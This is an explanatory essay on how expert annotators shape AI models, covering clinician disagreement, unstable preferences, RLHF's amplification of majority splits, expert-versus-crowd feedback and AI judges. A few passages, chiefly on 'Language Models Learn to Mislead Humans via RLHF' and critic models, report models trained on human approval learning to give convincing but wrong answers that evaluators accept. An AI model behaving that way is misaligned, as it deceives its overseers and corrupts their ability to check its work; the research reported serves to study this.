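Larger groups of clinicians have disagreed too. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes work with more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners. Some of them wrote ideal responses, and psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 model responses about serious mental health situations. When clinicians judged whether a response was desirable or undesirable, they agreed 71–77% of the time, which OpenAI calls "fair" reliability.

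The 71–77% agreement isn't directly comparable with 0.087–0.295 because the figures measure different things. OpenAI mentions no correction for chance. If two clinicians each mark half the responses as desirable, chance agreement is 50%, and 71–77% corresponds to a kappa of 0.42–0.54. If each marks 70% as desirable, chance agreement is 58% and kappa is only 0.31–0.45. OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the share marked desirable, so the corrected figure could be decent or poor. Raters also agree more easily when choosing between two verdicts than when using a five-point scale.

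Agreement in this range isn't unique to psychiatry. GDPval's experts also agreed with each other 71% of the time. Using a model to grade, as HealthBench does, may be reasonable when the model matches physicians about as often as they match each other. But a single model will tend to take the same side of a disputed point every time, whereas a group of physicians with different standards will give varied verdicts.

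OpenAI dealt with disagreement about mental health partly by writing its own detailed guides to desired and undesired behaviour, which outside experts reviewed. It then automatically scored its models on how well they followed the guides. The new GPT-5 complied in 91% of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version. These scores measure progress towards OpenAI's definition of a good response, which some of the clinicians may not fully share. Clinicians also compared the new model with GPT-4o and found 52% fewer undesired answers about suicide and self-harm. Their disagreement about individual answers makes this estimate less precise, but it could hardly explain an improvement of that size across 630 answers.

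### Preferences that may not be settled

Annotators can also disagree with themselves. Each psychiatrist in Jafari's study scored each reply only once, so nobody knows whether C would have given the same scores a month later. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should check whether annotators' judgments are consistent over time before deciding how to combine people's preferences, because some recorded preferences may not be settled preferences.

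Their argument draws on decades of survey research. In 1964, Philip Converse reported that many people who answered the same political question months apart gave almost unrelated answers. They seemed to have no opinion and to have made one up because someone asked. Survey researchers call such an answer a non-attitude. A constructed preference contains a little more information, because the person weighs real considerations, though only those that the wording or the moment brings to mind.

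Ghafouri and colleagues found apparent examples of both non-attitudes and constructed preferences in public datasets. In PRISM, one person scored the same exchange, a "Hello" and a friendly offer of help, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Another scored the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then 54, perhaps finding it balanced the first time and evasive the second. The researchers examined 44 cases in PRISM in which someone's scores for an identical reply differed by at least 15 points, and classified 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. These classifications are the researchers' interpretations, and they chose only inconsistent cases, so the proportions don't apply to the whole dataset.

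Ghafouri and colleagues also analyzed *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), a dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. Most were more consistent. On three pairs of prompts that Ghafouri and colleagues considered equivalent, 71% of the paired scores were within 15 points of each other and 17% were more than 30 points apart. But when they removed the more inconsistent annotators, they report, the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

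There are several reasons to treat this figure with caution. According to an appendix to the same paper, 17 prompts flipped when only the more consistent half of the annotators remained, and 11 when only the less consistent half did. If the total was all 150 prompts, 17 flips would be 11% and the two results together would be 18.7%, so the headline figure may combine them. The simulation also used panels of only five people, and Li and colleagues had deliberately filled the dataset with borderline prompts, so majorities were easy to change.

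A deeper problem is that the researchers' measure of inconsistency can't distinguish random answers from some careful ones. They compared how much a person's ratings varied within a theme, such as privacy, with how much they varied across random groups of prompts. Someone who answers at random will vary as much within a theme as across random groups, but so will someone who ignores the theme and carefully separates mild requests from serious ones. Removing both people therefore removes a reasonable way of judging harm along with the noise. The more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average, so the filter also makes the dataset stricter. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown whether such filtering produces better reward models.

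Li and colleagues recruited ordinary participants through Prolific, not experts. A cardiologist presumably has firmer views on chest pain than an ordinary participant has on how to score "Hello". But experts may not have a settled opinion on every question a developer asks about their field. A psychiatrist with ten years of practice may never have considered how often a chatbot should remind people that it isn't a doctor, and may make up a standard when asked.

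Checking for this takes little extra work. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items between the original and the repeat, and aiming for 15 to 20 repeats per person. In Jafari's study, that would have meant showing each psychiatrist 18 replies a second time. The researchers also recommend an "unsure" option, since an annotator who has to choose will record a preference even if she has none.

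### How a 60–40 split becomes 98–2

Suppose 100 psychiatrists compare two replies to a user who hints at suicidal thoughts. Reply A gives a crisis line number immediately. Reply B first asks what has been happening and offers the number later. Sixty prefer A, forty prefer B, and all are sure of their choice.

A reward model that fits these comparisons exactly gives A a 60% chance of winning. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the score gap is

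r_A − r_B = ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41

The reward model has so far preserved the split. Reinforcement learning then raises the score, less the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Suppose that model was equally likely to give either reply and that the penalty strength β is 0.1. Training makes A more likely as long as A still earns more than B after the penalty. It has nothing left to gain when the two are equal, which happens when

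0.41 = 0.1 × ln(p / (1 − p))

where p is the probability of reply A. The odds of A over B are then e^(0.41/0.1), which is the same as 1.5 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 58 to 1. The model gives reply A about 98% of the time.

| Experts who prefer A | Model gives A, β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.02 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 88% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | Over 99.9% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | Over 99.9% |
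| 70% | 70% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Training reproduces the experts' split only when the penalty strength, β, is 1, and InstructGPT's was 0.02. These results assume that training runs to completion and that only two replies are possible. Real models can give countless replies, and developers may rescale the scores or stop training early, so the exact percentages will differ, but training still exaggerates the majority's lead whenever β is below 1.

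If the developer records only the majority's verdict on each pair, the split disappears even earlier, because A wins every time in the reward model's training data. Even a full set of comparisons is ambiguous unless it shows who made each one. A hundred undecided psychiatrists who each pick A six times out of ten would produce the same score gap as sixty who always pick A and forty who always pick B.

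Whether this exaggeration is harmful depends on the question. If 60% of pharmacists give the right dose and 40% the wrong one, a model that gives the right dose 98% of the time does much better than the pharmacists. With the two replies about suicide, people lose an alternative. A patient who gets nowhere with one psychiatrist can try another with a different approach, but nearly everyone who writes to this model will get reply A. A reply that offers the number and also asks what has been happening might have satisfied most of the hundred, but they were not shown one.

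### What role the experts have

How a developer should treat disagreement among experts depends on why it consulted them. Coyne sees annotators playing two roles in OpenAI's and Anthropic's early projects, extending the designers' judgement and providing evidence the designers lack. He adds a third role, authority, in which the annotators' verdict counts because of who they are, usually a fair sample of the people affected. The developer then accepts their verdict even when it would have decided differently.

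| Role | Whom to select | How to check the work | How to combine verdicts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extending the designers' judgement | People who judge as the designers would | Agreement with the designers' answers and between annotators | Majority verdict |
| Evidence about a fact | People with expertise in the subject | Agreement between annotators | Usually the majority verdict |
| Evidence about what a community thinks | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Not by agreement, since a community may be divided | Keep the percentages |
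| Authority | A random, representative sample | Not by agreement with anyone | A fair voting rule, with majority rule as the usual starting point |

Annotators can also disagree because unclear instructions lead them to answer different questions. An annotator asked "Which best fits company policy?" is meant to apply the designers' view, while one asked "Given what you know, is this true?" is meant to provide evidence. Many real instructions ask only which answer is more helpful or less harmful, so annotators may take on different roles without saying so. Coyne suspects that this vagueness accounts for some of the low agreement in published projects.

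For a factual question, such as whether a dose of paracetamol is right, experts should provide evidence of the correct answer. The developer should ask pharmacists rather than poll the public, and compare their answers with each other rather than with its own staff's. A 60–40 split among pharmacists on a dose suggests that the question is faulty or some of the pharmacists are mistaken, and someone should find out which before a model trains on their answers.

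The clinical question about the crisis line combines two questions. One is factual, namely which reply leads more people to get help. Psychiatrists' experience is evidence about that, but it may be weak evidence. Jafari and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which clinicians predicted suicide only marginally better than chance. A majority vote among such judges doesn't settle much, and the developer would learn more by following up what users did after each kind of reply than by consulting another hundred psychiatrists.

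The other part is a trade-off. An abrupt referral may help one person in danger sooner but drive several others away, and someone has to decide how many such losses are acceptable. Psychiatrists can foresee the consequences better than most people, but their training doesn't entitle them to decide this alone. Patients, carers and peer supporters also have a stake, and Jafari and colleagues expect that including them would increase disagreement. Coyne's general advice is to split annotation into separate questions and design a process for each. Here, a developer could ask clinicians about the likely effects of each reply and a representative group of patients about the trade-off.

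Some disagreements are moral, such as whether a model should help a terminally ill adult compare countries where assisted dying is legal. A physician can explain the procedures, but no professional licence shows that its holder is right about whether the model should help. Coyne rules out treating annotators' judgments as evidence of the right answer when reasonable people persistently disagree and no independent standard settles the matter. Someone who believes in moral facts could object that thoughtful people's verdicts are evidence of those facts. The developer would still have to decide who counts as morally thoughtful, and people who disagree about assisted dying may well disagree about that too.

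That leaves the developer two options. It can decide for itself, hire annotators who apply its policy consistently, and treat departures from the policy as mistakes. The decision may be unpopular, but everyone knows who is responsible for it. Or the developer can give the decision to a random sample of the public. It then can't remove people for being outliers, since their right to a say doesn't depend on agreeing with anyone. A model that almost always follows the 60% majority would be no more surprising than a candidate who wins the whole office with 60% of the vote. But a minority that loses every such vote would have a legitimate complaint, and Coyne notes that philosophers disagree about whether majority rule is enough.

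Coyne compares annotators who have authority to a small legislature. Unlike legislators, today's paid experts usually judge alone, without hearing the other side's arguments. Many don't know whose model they are training, and the vendor can close their accounts. Coyne also warns that a company may advertise its experts' independence while keeping the final say, which would make the experts seem partly responsible for harmful answers they had no power to prevent.

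### Averaging or preserving disagreement

Jafari and colleagues argue that an average score can represent a view no expert holds. When psychiatrist A gives a reply 4 for boundaries and psychiatrist C gives it 2, the average is 3. In their rubric, a 3 means a partial disclaimer in a reply that is still mildly over-directive, which neither psychiatrist had reported. Averaging also hides which errors the developer has chosen to risk. If one psychiatrist in three thinks a reply could lead to a death, a majority vote discards that warning.

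There is still a good case for averaging experts' scores, because it reduces the random error present even in principled disagreements. In Jafari's study, the overall reliability of a single psychiatrist's score was 0.27, while the average of three scores had a reliability of 0.53. The standard formula predicts that averaging 14 psychiatrists' scores for severity of harm would raise reliability to 0.75, which counts as excellent. Scores for boundaries would need 32 psychiatrists to reach that level. Jafari and colleagues are right that larger pools can't resolve the disagreement, in the sense that the psychiatrists would still hold different views. But another 32 psychiatrists should produce much the same averages, so the result would be a dependable summary of the profession's views, although not necessarily a coherent policy.

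Averaging also gives every expert the same influence. The alternatives require someone, usually the developer, to choose whose philosophy should prevail. With only two or three verdicts per item, nobody can reliably tell whether a disagreement reflects a philosophy or a bad habit, so a developer that preserves every disagreement will also preserve many mistakes.

One way to preserve disagreement is to ask experts to state their approach before they start, as Jafari and colleagues recommend, and to label each score with it. A crisis service could then give more weight to clinicians whose approach suits people in immediate danger. This works less well for a general chatbot, where it's often unclear whether a user is in crisis or just curious. Coyne discusses another method, jury learning, which trains a model to predict each annotator's verdict separately. The developer must then choose explicitly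 which kinds of people make up the jury for a given question, and in what proportions.

Developers can also use expert disagreement to guide a model's behavior. Jafari and colleagues suggest that when experts are likely to be divided, a model should act more cautiously or pass the case to a person. But experts may also disagree about what caution requires. Expert A thinks a cautious reply to a suicidal user is one that can't hurt anyone, while Expert B thinks a safe but impersonal reply is dangerous because the user may never come back.

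However a developer handles disagreement, it should keep each expert's verdict and record who gave it. An average of 3 doesn't show whether every expert gave a 3 or half gave a 2 and half a 4, and the developer can always calculate the average later from the individual scores.

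## What expert feedback adds to a model's abilities

To test whether cardiologists' feedback improves a model's answers about heart disease, a developer could have cardiologists and ordinary annotators judge the same 10,000 pairs of answers. It could then train one copy of the model on each group's judgments and ask other specialists to score the copies' answers without knowing which copy wrote them. Any difference in scores beyond chance would come from the choice of annotators.

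The developer would also have to decide whether the two groups get the same number of judgments or the same budget. One verdict from a cardiologist might cost as much as five from ordinary annotators. If the cardiologist is right 80% of the time and the others only 60%, she is better value. But if the five annotators judge independently and are each right 75% of the time, their majority is right about 90% of the time, which makes them better value than the cardiologist.

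OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published no comparison of this kind. They may have run some privately, as Chinese developers reportedly do by training models with and without a purchased dataset. The public evidence comes from studies that hold only some of these things equal.

### What happens when a judge misses the error

Suppose one answer about a drug interaction is correct but cautious, and another is wrong but confident. Annotators who notice the error pick the correct answer, and those who miss it pick the confident one. If cardiologists notice the error 80% of the time, a reward model trained on their choices scores the correct answer 1.39 points higher. If ordinary annotators notice it 30% of the time, the wrong answer scores 0.85 points higher. Reinforcement learning then makes the model more likely to give the wrong answer, and collecting more comparisons from the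 same annotators won't correct this.

Training switches from reinforcing an error to discouraging it once annotators notice it more than half the time. Annotators who notice it 60% of the time still teach the model to avoid it, though less strongly than cardiologists who notice it 95% of the time. Expertise could therefore make a large difference on some questions and almost none on others, and an average over a broad dataset would hide this.

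*GPQA* (Rein and colleagues, 2023) showed how large the gap in knowledge between specialists and other educated people can be. Its 448 difficult multiple-choice questions were written by specialists in biology, physics and chemistry. Other specialists in the same field answered 65% of them correctly. Highly educated people from other fields answered 34% correctly, although they could search the web and spent over half an hour per question on average. Guessing would give 25%. Judging an answer is a different task from answering a question, but someone who can't find the right answer in half an hour will often miss the flaw in a fluent wrong one. Models have since outscored the specialists on this test, but the gap between the two groups of people remains.

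In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo found that annotators noticed fewer factual errors when a model worded its answers assertively. They also found early signs that training on human feedback makes models more assertive.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) examined how training affects the problem. The researchers chose reading questions and programming problems because a program could check the answers. They trained a model with human feedback methods, then recruited people with relevant expertise from Upwork and universities to judge its answers from before and after training. Approval rose much more than correctness. On problems that both versions got wrong, the share of answers that evaluators accepted rose by about 24 percentage points for the reading questions and 18 for the programs. The evaluators had only a few minutes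 per answer, so the result shows that hiring skilled people is not enough if they have to rush, but not what the same people would have caught with more time.

### Nvidia's specialist annotators

Later researchers tried to fix the problem by using better-qualified annotators. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), Nvidia collected more than 40,000 comparisons from over 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions. Annotators needed a relevant degree to judge science and mathematics, software engineering experience to judge code, and fluency in the language to judge multilingual answers. The requirements for general questions were lower. Three to five people judged each pair, and Nvidia kept the three verdicts that agreed most.

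The researchers trained separate reward models from Llama 3.3 70B on different parts of the data. They then measured how often each one ranked the correct answer higher on two benchmarks, RM-Bench and JudgeBench. In the "hard" part of RM-Bench, the wrong answer in each pair is longer or more elaborately formatted.

| Training data | Comparisons | RM-Bench | RM-Bench, hard part | JudgeBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
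| General | 18,638 | 77.1% | 67.5% | 69.7% |
| Science and mathematics | 4,918 | 78.4% | 70.1% | 68.9% |
| Code | 8,857 | 73.5% | 52.2% | 72.0% |
| Multilingual | 8,063 | 82.4% | 80.0% | 69.4% |
| First three together | 32,413 | 79.9% | 71.1% | 73.7% |

The science and mathematics data did about as well as the general data with roughly a quarter of the comparisons. Adding the specialists' science, mathematics and code data to the general data raised both overall scores by three to four points. These results could reflect better feedback from specialists, the different prompts they judged or, for the combined data, its larger size. To separate these causes, Nvidia would have had to give the science prompts to its general annotators too.

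Feedback from experts in a field does not always produce the best reward model for that field. The reward model trained only on software engineers' judgments was worse at judging code than the one trained on science and mathematics. It got 65.5% of RM-Bench's code items right, against 68.5%, and 54.8% of JudgeBench's, against 66.7%. (JudgeBench has only 42 coding items, so the second gap is five answers.) Wang and colleagues plausibly suggest that this is because the tests measure only correctness, while Nvidia had asked the engineers to consider comments and coding style too, as a good colleague might when reviewing code. This would also explain why the model did so badly on the hard part of RM-Bench, where the wrong answer looks better.

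Nvidia also used the reward models to train Llama 3.3 70B itself. On WildBench, a test based on real users' requests, the model's score rose from 52.5 to 60.0 with the reward model trained on the first three sets, and to 58.9 with Nvidia's previous reward model. The new data therefore helped a little more, but there was also over three times as much of it, and the previous reward model started from an older version of Llama.

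### When experts and crowdworkers judge the same answers

*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compares the judgments of crowdworkers and screened experts on the same prompts. It uses MultiPref, a public dataset in which two crowdworkers and two experts judged each of 10,461 pairs of answers. On 2,885 pairs, the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the two experts. On 9.2% of those pairs (about 265), the experts picked one answer and the crowdworkers picked the other.

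Some of these reversals would happen even if the experts had no special skill. If all four annotators came from the same pool, each picked the better answer 80% of the time, and nobody declared a tie, two pairs that each agreed internally would still pick opposite winners about 11% of the time. Jha doesn't compare two groups of the same kind, so his figure doesn't show how much expertise changed the results. The experts also disagreed with each other on half of all items.

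Both groups' judgments produced the same ranking of the six models in MultiPref. Jha calculates that this was partly luck, and that with ten models the choice of group would change the ranking 86% of the time. A reward model, however, learns from individual judgments instead of rankings. Jha thinks the differences between the groups' individual judgments would affect training, but he did not train a reward model to test this, and the dataset doesn't show which group was right.

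### Training on a vendor's expert tasks

Surge has published some of the most detailed results from training on paid expert work. Its founder, Edwin Chen, is an author of all three papers discussed here.

*Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (Mehta, Ritchie and Chen, 2026) describes training Kimi K2.7 Code, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on 1,700 expert-written tasks. In 1,000 of them, the model had to make a requested change to existing software. Its reward was the share of hidden tests for the new behaviour that it passed, or zero if it broke anything that had worked before. In the other 700, it had to produce a particular result in a command-line environment.

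After training, Kimi did better on all six outside tests. On DeepSWE, which tests adding new features to existing software, it solved 43.4% of tasks, up from 31.0%. On SWE-Marathon, which tests building whole systems, a job that can take hours, it solved five of 20 tasks, up from one. The smallest gain was on SWE-Bench Pro, from 60.1% to 64.8%.

The experts' detailed specifications helped training by dividing each task into requirements that tests could check separately, which is necessary for giving partial credit. Kimi tried each task eight times, and the training procedure compared the attempts. When a model solves a task only 5% of the time, all eight attempts fail in 66% of cases, and the model can then learn only from partial credit.

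One test task listed 20 requirements for a web application. Before training, Kimi built nearly all of it but put two functions in the wrong place and failed 16 of the 137 hidden tests. After training, it passed them all. Mehta and colleagues conclude from such cases that Kimi already had most of the knowledge it needed and learned to complete the work. They also cite an earlier Surge experiment in which training on office work, with no software tasks, raised a model's score on SWE-Bench Pro from 20.5% to 26.3%. If thoroughness carries over from one kind of task to another, a well-written training task is valuable even if its author isn't one of the world's best programmers.

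In a later study, *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super*, Mehta and Chen (2026) trained Nvidia's model on five expert-written datasets, one at a time. Scores on 12 tests rose by 4.5 to 13.8 points. The model improved even though Nvidia had already trained it with both verifiable rewards and human feedback, according to *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026).

AutomationBench, which another group built, provides some of the best evidence because a program checks the results. After training, Nemotron completed 27.5% of the office tasks, up from 14.8%. In one task, it had to send account statements to clients in line with company policy. Before training, it never opened the inbox, where a manager's message set a minimum balance, and it sent a statement to a client below the minimum. The trained model read the message and sent only the correct statement. Across all tasks,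 the share of attempts in which it opened neither the inbox nor the company chat fell from 74.3% to 41.2%.

Other results warrant more caution. Surge built four of the 12 tests, and its experts wrote the material for a fifth. On four tests, the model that judged Nemotron's final answers had also scored its training, so some of those gains may reflect that model's scoring tendencies. The coding data made no detectable difference on SWE-bench Verified. The chart data raised scores on a chart-reading test by 11.2 points when Nemotron could run code but by only 0.2 points when it couldn't, because Nemotron had learned to measure charts with code and had hardly improved at reading them without it.

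Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026) make a more direct case for human experts in *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*. In one example, a user asks for help improving their Spanish while fluently summarizing an economics article in that language. A beginner's vocabulary list would score well on a rubric based on the literal request. Surge therefore writes down what the user really wants before writing any criteria, and the researchers argue that model-written rubrics tend to miss such unstated aims. Training a small model on 1,000 prompts with expert rubrics raised its score on MultiChallenge, another group's test of longer conversations, by 10.1 points.

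All three papers compare the trained model with the same model before training, and extra practice on suitable tasks would probably improve a model whoever wrote the tasks. To measure what the experts added, Surge would have to train another copy of the model on the same number of tasks written by less qualified people or by models. Gunjal and colleagues came closer by training models on different rubrics for the same medical prompts. Physicians' rubrics worked no better than model-written ones based on reference answers. But that experiment compared experts with models, so it doesn't show how less qualified people would have done.

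### Does large spending prove large benefit?

Wang and colleagues point out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI still hire specialists even though they have the strongest models, and take this as a sign that specialists' data remains valuable. Such heavy spending suggests that the companies believe the data is useful, but the data can be worth buying even if it improves a model only slightly.

Some of the money pays for evaluation. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025) paid experts $250 an hour, through Surge, to judge answers for a test of reward models, with three people judging each example. A developer can use such work to see which of its systems is best, which may lead to better models later, but no model learns directly from it.

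A laboratory can also buy expert data as insurance. Suppose the data costs $1 billion a year, and the laboratory sees a 10% chance of losing $15 billion of business to a rival if it doesn't buy. The expected loss is $1.5 billion, so buying makes sense even though the data will probably make no difference. If every laboratory reasons this way, they all buy because their rivals do.

A laboratory may also order work in a new field, such as insurance or chemical engineering, to find out whether training helps there, and in some cases it won't. High prices don't show that the training helps either, since a dermatologist is expensive because she can also earn good money treating patients.

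Repeat orders are better evidence than total spending that expert feedback improves a model. A developer that keeps buying tax-law tasks after measuring their effect on its own model has probably seen an improvement. Vendors' revenue figures don't separate these orders from those placed for evaluation or experiments.

### What can replace an expert's judgment

With AI feedback, a reward model learns from a language model's choices as it would from people's. An AI judge costs far less than a specialist and doesn't get tired, but people still have to decide what it should look for and supply trusted judgments to test it against. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes using a set of trusted human judgments to guide models as they label a much larger dataset.

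AI judges can be unstable. Jha had three open models judge pairs of responses from MultiPref, then judge them again with the order of each pair reversed. The judges reversed their preference on 24–45% of the pairs. Changing only the reply format altered one judge's verdict on more than half of the pairs he tested. All three judges also agreed with the crowdworkers more often than with the experts, by about 4 to 7 points, so a developer that replaced experts with such judges might get feedback closer to that of crowdworkers. However, these were fairly small models, and the tendency to agree with crowdworkers was weaker in the more stable ones.

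Expert knowledge can make a cheap AI judge more accurate. Gunjal and colleagues took answers that medical practitioners had approved, made flawed copies of them, and tested whether AI judges preferred the originals. Judges of every size did better when they had a rubric for the question, and better still when the rubric's author had worked from a reference answer. The smallest judges improved most, because they needed someone else's knowledge to identify what to check.

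| Substitute | What it takes over | What people still supply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI feedback | Choosing the better answer | Standards to judge by, and trusted verdicts to test the judge |
| Model-written rubrics | Listing what deserves credit | Good reference answers, for the best results |
| Verifiable rewards | Marking answers right or wrong | Problems with correct answers or sound tests |
| Synthetic tasks | Inventing work to practise on | Real documents, and tests that show which skills matter |

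With verifiable rewards, millions of attempts can be scored against a single correct answer, so an hour a mathematician spends writing answers produces much more feedback than an hour spent grading. But software tests usually don't measure whether another programmer could understand the code, one of the qualities Nvidia asked its engineers to consider. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* describes sending each training task either to an automatic check or to a reward model, so Nvidia evidently still needs both.

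Models can also create the tasks. Nvidia built an environment for training models in financial research, with a search tool for American companies' official filings, and had models generate the questions and example solutions. The environment targets the skills measured by an existing test of financial agents. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026) describes a more automated method, in which a model turns a workflow into a vague request and awards credit for steps such as checking logs or undoing a faulty change. An attempt that does something forbidden scores zero. If the workflow is wrong, however, the model in training still earns credit for following it.

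### Helping experts judge what they can't check alone

As models improve, even a specialist may need days to find a flaw in their work. Confirming an error is often much easier than finding it. A mathematician might need ten hours to check every step of a long proof, but only twenty minutes to decide whether an objection to the ninth step is right. A model that raises good objections could let her judge many more proofs and catch errors she would otherwise have missed.

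In 2024, OpenAI tested this idea with CriticGPT, a model it had trained to point out bugs in code. Reviewers who used it wrote more thorough critiques than reviewers working alone, and they reported fewer imaginary bugs than CriticGPT did by itself. More recently, AI assistance helped Epoch AI's review of FrontierMath uncover fatal errors in problems that mathematicians had already vetted.

A critic model that finds no errors gives only limited reassurance, since it may have the same blind spot as the model that wrote the answer. Training a critic on people's approval could also teach it to raise convincing but wrong objections, just as other models learned to give convincing but wrong answers.

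Experts can guard against this by testing their assistant. In *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, rubric writers first grade an answer by hand and compare their verdict with the AI judge's. They then edit the answer so that the correct verdict changes, and check that the judge's verdict changes too. One criterion told the model to avoid alliteration in a poem, and the judge flagged the phrase "his heart". The rubric writer had to explain that only the deliberate repetition of stressed consonants counted. This method tests a judge on cases the expert understands, so it can't guarantee that the judge will be right on harder ones.

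### Will the demand last?

Chen at Surge and Foody at Mercor both sell expert work and benefit if customers think it will stay scarce. Their best argument is that experts are needed wherever models fail, and that as models improve, this need shifts to harder work instead of disappearing. A model can't reliably write the answer key for a task it can't do. Even after training on expert tasks, Kimi solved only five of the 66 tasks in Terminal-Bench 4, a difficult test of command-line work. Nemotron met every criterion on only 24.2% of the questions in Surge's test of professional documents. Mercor's figures suggest that existing tests cover about 5% of the tasks in American occupations. The company's rapid growth in 2026 shows that customers had not yet found a cheaper substitute for everything it sells.

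The opposing argument is that each new method needs fewer expert hours. QED-Nano's training, for example, used human-written problems and solutions but needed no medalists to grade proofs. *RubricArmor* reports that training on model-written rubrics for about 2,000 everyday requests raised a small model's win rate on a general chat test by 56% relative to its starting level. That result doesn't cover professional work, where mistakes are harder to notice, but Gunjal and colleagues' medical results suggest that even there an expert may only need to supply or approve a good answer.

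Surge's own findings could support either side. If 1,700 tasks can improve a model on work it wasn't trained on, each task is worth more, but a developer may also need fewer of them. Suppose an expert task costs $1,000 and a developer wants to cover 800 occupations. The total would be $1.36 billion if every occupation needed its own 1,700 tasks, but $80 million if good working habits carried over and 100 tasks per occupation were enough.

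Tasks also become less useful as models improve. The best models now complete most of Mercor's APEX-Agents tasks, and a model learns little from a task it nearly always completes. Developers may therefore keep buying new tasks, even if each set is small. Grading ordinary answers is the work most likely to shrink, because an AI judge with a good rubric can already do much of it. Writing difficult tasks and establishing the right answers should last longer, but this work suits fewer people, and a vendor can sell the same task to several laboratories.

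## How the choice of annotators can shape a model's values

An automatic check can show whether a model calculated a drug dose correctly, but not which side it should take on immigration. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) uses the question "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" A model may defend immigration, oppose it or stay neutral, and its answers have a slant if it nearly always takes the same side on such questions.

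The people who judged a model's answers are only one possible source of its slant. The others are the developer's written rules for the model, the instructions the developer gave to annotators, and the texts the model learned from in pre-training.

### Four sources of the same slant

Any of the four sources could make a model defend immigration, so the finished model's answers don't show which one did. To find out, a developer would have to train several models that differ only in one source and ask them all the same questions.

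| Source | How it could make a model defend immigration | What to vary in an experiment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The developer's written rules | A rule tells the model to challenge prejudice, and training treats many arguments against immigration as prejudice | The rules |
| Instructions to annotators | Annotators have to mark down any answer that could offend someone | The instructions, with similar annotators judging the same answers |
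| Annotators' own judgements | Annotators favour immigration and prefer answers they agree with | The group of annotators, with the same answers and instructions |
| Pre-training texts | Most of the texts about immigration defended it | The starting model, with the same judgements |

Two starting models usually differ in design as well as pre-training text. A cleaner experiment would be to pre-train the same design twice on different texts, but this costs far more than repeating post-training.

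It is also hard to tell whether annotators have different values or just read the instructions differently. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. If nurses prefer the supportive answer and engineers the informative one, the reason may be that they understand the word differently, not that their values differ. Showing them the same items twice won't reveal this, because each annotator applies their own meaning consistently. A developer could test for it by defining "helpful" in the instructions and seeing whether the gap between the groups shrinks.

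*From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a way to isolate the effect of judgements by adding a known amount of bias. The researchers start with 200 comparisons of answers about hiring and alter the preferences by different doses. A dose of 0 leaves the preferences unchanged, and a dose of 1 makes every preference favour the answer that fits a gender stereotype. They train a reward model at each dose and use it to choose the answers a language model learns from. If the language model's bias rises with the dose, the altered preferences must be the cause. The method can show how readily training passes on a bias, but not how biased real annotators are.

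### Comparing models with opinion polls

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) gave nine models about 1,500 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center polls and compared the answers with those of 60 groups of Americans. Models that had only been pre-trained tended to answer more like people with lower incomes, while models trained on human feedback tended to answer more like liberals and people with high incomes and university degrees.

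This fits what OpenAI disclosed about the annotators for InstructGPT. Most of those who answered its survey had degrees, and about three-quarters were under 35. But most came from the United States or Southeast Asia, so American polls are an imperfect guide to their opinions. The trained models also learned from OpenAI's instructions and from example answers. The comparison suggests that something after pre-training changed the models' opinions, but it can't show that the annotators' own views caused the change.

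### Groups that rate the same answers differently

PRISM, the 2024 dataset with the Zuma example, made it easier to study who prefers what. It records 27,172 comparisons by 1,500 people from 75 countries, who talked to 21 models, along with information about each person. But people chose their own prompts, and only one person judged the answers to each, which limits comparisons between groups. If older people gave lower scores, they might be harder to please, or they might have asked about subjects that models handle badly.

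Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate replies to prompts about gender, all drawn from the same set of 1,761 replies. Each person rated five replies on a scale of 1 to 5 for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. Men rated the replies 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them about 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants 44% more than White participants.

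These percentages come from a statistical model of ordered ratings, so they probably describe the odds of a higher rating, not the average score. If a woman has a 50% chance of rating a reply as toxic, a man with 18% lower odds would have a 45% chance. Raters of the same sex also disagreed a lot. Corrected for chance, agreement about toxicity was only 0.38 among women and the same among men. A rater's sex is therefore a poor predictor of how that person will rate a particular reply.

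Some studies find no clear group differences. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), 550 people read short scenarios and chose the better of two actions, with ten people judging each scenario. Every demographic group the researchers recorded chose actions that showed a particular trait at similar rates. Ali and colleagues, by contrast, used a model without safety training and a subject on which men and women might well differ. Who the annotators are probably matters more on some questions than on others.

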